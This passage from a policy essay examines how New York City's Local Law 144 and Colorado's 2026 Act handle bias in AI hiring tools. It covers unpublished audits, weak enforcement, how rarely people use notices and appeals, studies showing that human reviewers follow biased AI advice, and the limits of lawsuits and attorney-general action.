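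Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can check that decision. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The law changed that company's behavior, but nobody knows whether its hiring became fairer.

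Colorado's 2026 Act has the same weakness, and the presumption of material influence helps only once someone investigates. The New York researchers would prefer a law that covers any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would be easier to check, but it would also cover some scores that recruiters ignore.

### Why most of the published audits look good

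The audits that employers did post were remarkably favorable. Of 386 ratios in them, only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

Employers may be hiding bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an unfavorable audit, because it is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though it may have stopped using the tool.

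The pattern could arise even if employers are honest, however. The city lets employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data for an audit, and pooling can hide bias in particular jobs. Researchers at pymetrics, the company behind the hiring games, had found no worrying gaps in its overall results before Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of Bommasani's co-authors, describes a hypothetical model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The average would look balanced even though applicants for both kinds of job would have reason to complain.

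Audits also leave some groups out. New York requires figures for sex and race but not for age or disability. Auditors may omit any racial group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because small numbers give unreliable ratios. Employers omitted a fifth of all ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

### Who checks the audits?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about the auditors' independence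 and the data.

The companies in that review had all published audits, because the city took their names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that used a biased tool and published no audit would not have been on those lists.

The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test the complaint system, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

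The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. That is a poor answer, because applicants who don't know that software scored them won't know to complain.

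Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department that enforces Local Law 144 has a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, but it gives no example of a penalty under the law. More inspectors also won't change which tools the law covers.

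### How many people use notices and appeals?

The 2026 Act depends on the rejected person to read the explanation, recognize that something is wrong, request her data or a review, and then persuade the reviewer. Evidence from other fields shows that people drop out at every stage.

Notices before a decision probably do the least. In the New York study, students searching for notices often failed to find one in 30 minutes, after clicking through 17 pages on average. Colorado's requirement that notices be clear and prominent should make them easier to find, but people also ignore links that are easy to find. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement.

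Job applicants who do read New York's notice can't do much with it. *Null Compliance* points out that an employer doesn't have to offer an alternative unless another law, such as disability law, requires one. Most applicants can therefore opt out only by not applying, although DLA Piper describes the notice as informing people of a right to opt out.

People probably pay more attention to a letter after a rejection, because it concerns something that has just happened to them. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, but there seem to be no reliable public figures on how many people read those letters or what they do next.

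The evidence is better on what happens when people check their data. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About 26 percent of the participants found at least one error that might matter, and 21 percent had a report changed after disputing it. Corrections changed the credit scores of 13 percent, and for 5 percent the improvement was large enough that they might have qualified for a cheaper loan.

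So the right to correct data is worth having, particularly for a tenant with someone else's eviction on her file. But these people had an expert guiding them through a report in a standard format. A rejected tenant in Colorado would be checking her data alone, and it may come from companies she has never heard of.

Health insurance offers the best figures on appeals. KFF, a health policy research organization, compiles them from insurers' reports to the federal government:

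| Type of refusal, 2023 | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Claims under plans sold on HealthCare.gov | Under 1% | 44% |
| Requests for advance approval under Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older and disabled people | 11.7% | 81.7% |

For every 1,000 refusals, that is about 96 reversals in Medicare Advantage and fewer than five on HealthCare.gov. The success rates show that many wrong refusals stand because nobody appeals. Most refusals may still have been right, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, often with a doctor's help.

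Software didn't necessarily make these refusals either, but the comparison is still useful. Job applicants will probably appeal less often than patients, because a patient who wins gets the treatment, while an applicant who wins may learn only that she was qualified for a job that has gone to someone else.

### Do reviewers correct a biased tool?

Companies often answer worries about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection that gives. Its 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The study compared white men with equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men.

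In some rounds, participants got no advice, and in others they got recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI's. Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favored one group, they favored that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. It made little difference which group the advice favored, so participants weren't merely using the AI as an excuse to act on their own prejudices.

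Hiring experience didn't help participants resist the advice. Those who thought the advice was poor or unimportant were more likely to resist it, but sometimes still followed it. Participants who took a test of unconscious bias before the task selected candidates who went against racial stereotypes 13 percent more often, but this effect was much smaller than that of the advice.

The 90 percent figure is a maximum. Some of the simulated tools were extreme, recommending every candidate of one race and none of another, and nobody's job depended on the choices people made. But the experiment also tested milder bias, based on how real language models ranked the résumés, and people followed that closely too.

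Because the candidates were equally good, a participant who interviewed the white men made no visible mistake in any one round. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up 1,526 rounds, so telling each reviewer to be careful may not prevent it.

Other studies report better results for human reviewers. At the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs for each job and contacted 23 people, and the more thought they gave to candidates, the more balanced their choices were between men and women. The portal hid candidates' names, photos and sex, which may have helped. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools, where employers still shortlisted 18 to 31 percent of the applicants an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

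People can also catch a tool's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who decided which calls about possible abuse needed an investigation. Because of a technical fault, some of the risk scores they saw were wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas a recruiter choosing between similar résumés has much less information to check a score against.

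It also matters when a reviewer sees the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice on making meals healthier, some of it wrong. People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for instance by choosing an answer before seeing the AI's, but they liked those designs least. This is one reason to have recruiters record a decision before opening the score, even though doing so lets a Colorado employer avoid the 2026 Act.

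### Re-examining a disputed decision

The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's advice while they were deciding. Under the 2026 Act, the reviewer's job is to reconsider a single rejection after the applicant has objected, perhaps with new evidence, and without deferring to the tool. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about recruiters who use a ranker every day, but much weaker evidence about these reviews.

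There seems to be no comparable experiment on human review of contested hiring, housing or credit decisions. But Medicare Advantage's high reversal rate suggests that a second look can change results, and so do Michigan's unemployment fraud cases. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. State staff later re-examined 22,427 cases that the system had handled without human involvement, and reversed 93 percent of them.

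Michigan's reviewers did well because the state, under pressure from lawsuits and critics, told them to check every file and gave them the power to reverse the result. An employer has less incentive to look for its own mistakes. A reviewer who knows that the company has already rejected someone, and that the job is no longer available, may find it easier to uphold the rejection.

Michigan had also given people notices and a right to appeal from the start. Many of the notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Reviews worked when the state did them for everyone, but by then the notices and appeals had already failed to protect thousands of people.

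### What one applicant can't see

An appeal works best when the error is specific to one person, such as an eviction record that belongs to someone else with the same name. It helps less for the accountant who lost out under the rule against long employment gaps, because her data is correct and the rule was applied to her as it is to everyone. The rule's harm to women shows only when someone compares men's and women's results.

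The earlier example allows a rough test of how much appeals could do about that. The ranker wrongly dropped 50 skilled people because of the gap rule, 10 men and 40 women. Suppose some of them appeal and win, and men and women do so at the same rate:

| Share of the 50 who appeal and win | Men who get through | Women who get through | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
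| 10% | 91 | 64 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 94 | 76 | 0.81 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

If 10 percent of the people the rule wrongly dropped appealed and won, about the rate at which Medicare Advantage patients overturn refusals, the ratio would barely change. Reaching four-fifths would take nearly 38 percent, far above any figure from health insurance. The next job opening would also start again from 0.67, because winning an appeal doesn't change the rule.

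A good explanation can still reveal a bad rule, even if it can't reveal a pattern. If the employer has to tell the accountant that the ranker rejected her for a two-year gap, she can guess that other women have gaps too, and a lawyer can pursue the claim. An employer that gets the same complaint from 15 women might also drop the rule on its own. This works for a simple rule with an obvious connection to sex, but not for a model that takes a little off the score for each of 200 features.

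Even a single applicant can sometimes detect a crude rule without help. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. One rejected applicant had, in effect, run a paired test by applying again with a later birth date, and she got an interview.

But people who compare their results with each other can also be misled. In 2019, several couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than husbands who shared their finances. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couples had good reason to be suspicious, but only someone with all the applicants' results could check whether they were right.

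### Could records, the attorney general or lawsuits fill the gap?

An investigator could learn a good deal about individual decisions from the records that the 2026 Act requires companies to keep. The records might also allow a more powerful test, which is to run the same applicants through different models. Bommasani and colleagues could do this with hundreds of pymetrics models because the company had kept both the models and the applicants' data. An investigator could use the same method to see how a ranker treats men and women with similar skills, or what happens without the gap rule.

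That would require the company to have kept a working copy of the ranker, not just its version number and a change log. The investigator would also need to know applicants' sex and race. The Act doesn't make companies collect this information, and names and addresses give only a rough indication of it.

The attorney general could demand these records while investigating a missing or misleading explanation, but he can't penalize a company under the 2026 Act for a discriminatory pattern, because the Act contains no duty to prevent one. Colorado's older anti-discrimination law lets the attorney general or the state's civil rights commission file a charge without waiting for a victim to complain, if the practice has a significant effect on the community. That power is well suited to the problem, but using it takes statisticians and lawyers, and the legislature funded less than half of one new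 job. New York's experience suggests that an understaffed office will end up waiting for complaints.

Private lawsuits can uncover a pattern of discrimination because the court can order a company to hand over its data on all applicants. But they are slow, and they require a plaintiff who suspects enough to sue. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and Dunham reported that in June 2026 the judge was still considering whether California's discrimination law applied to the company. An applicant whom the ranker rejects in 2027 might wait until the 2030s for an answer. By then the employer could lawfully have discarded its records of her rejection, unless someone had sued in time to stop it.

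Companies' own regular testing would be quicker, if they tested each job separately and outsiders could check the results. Neither New York's law nor Colorado's 2026 Act requires testing of this kind.
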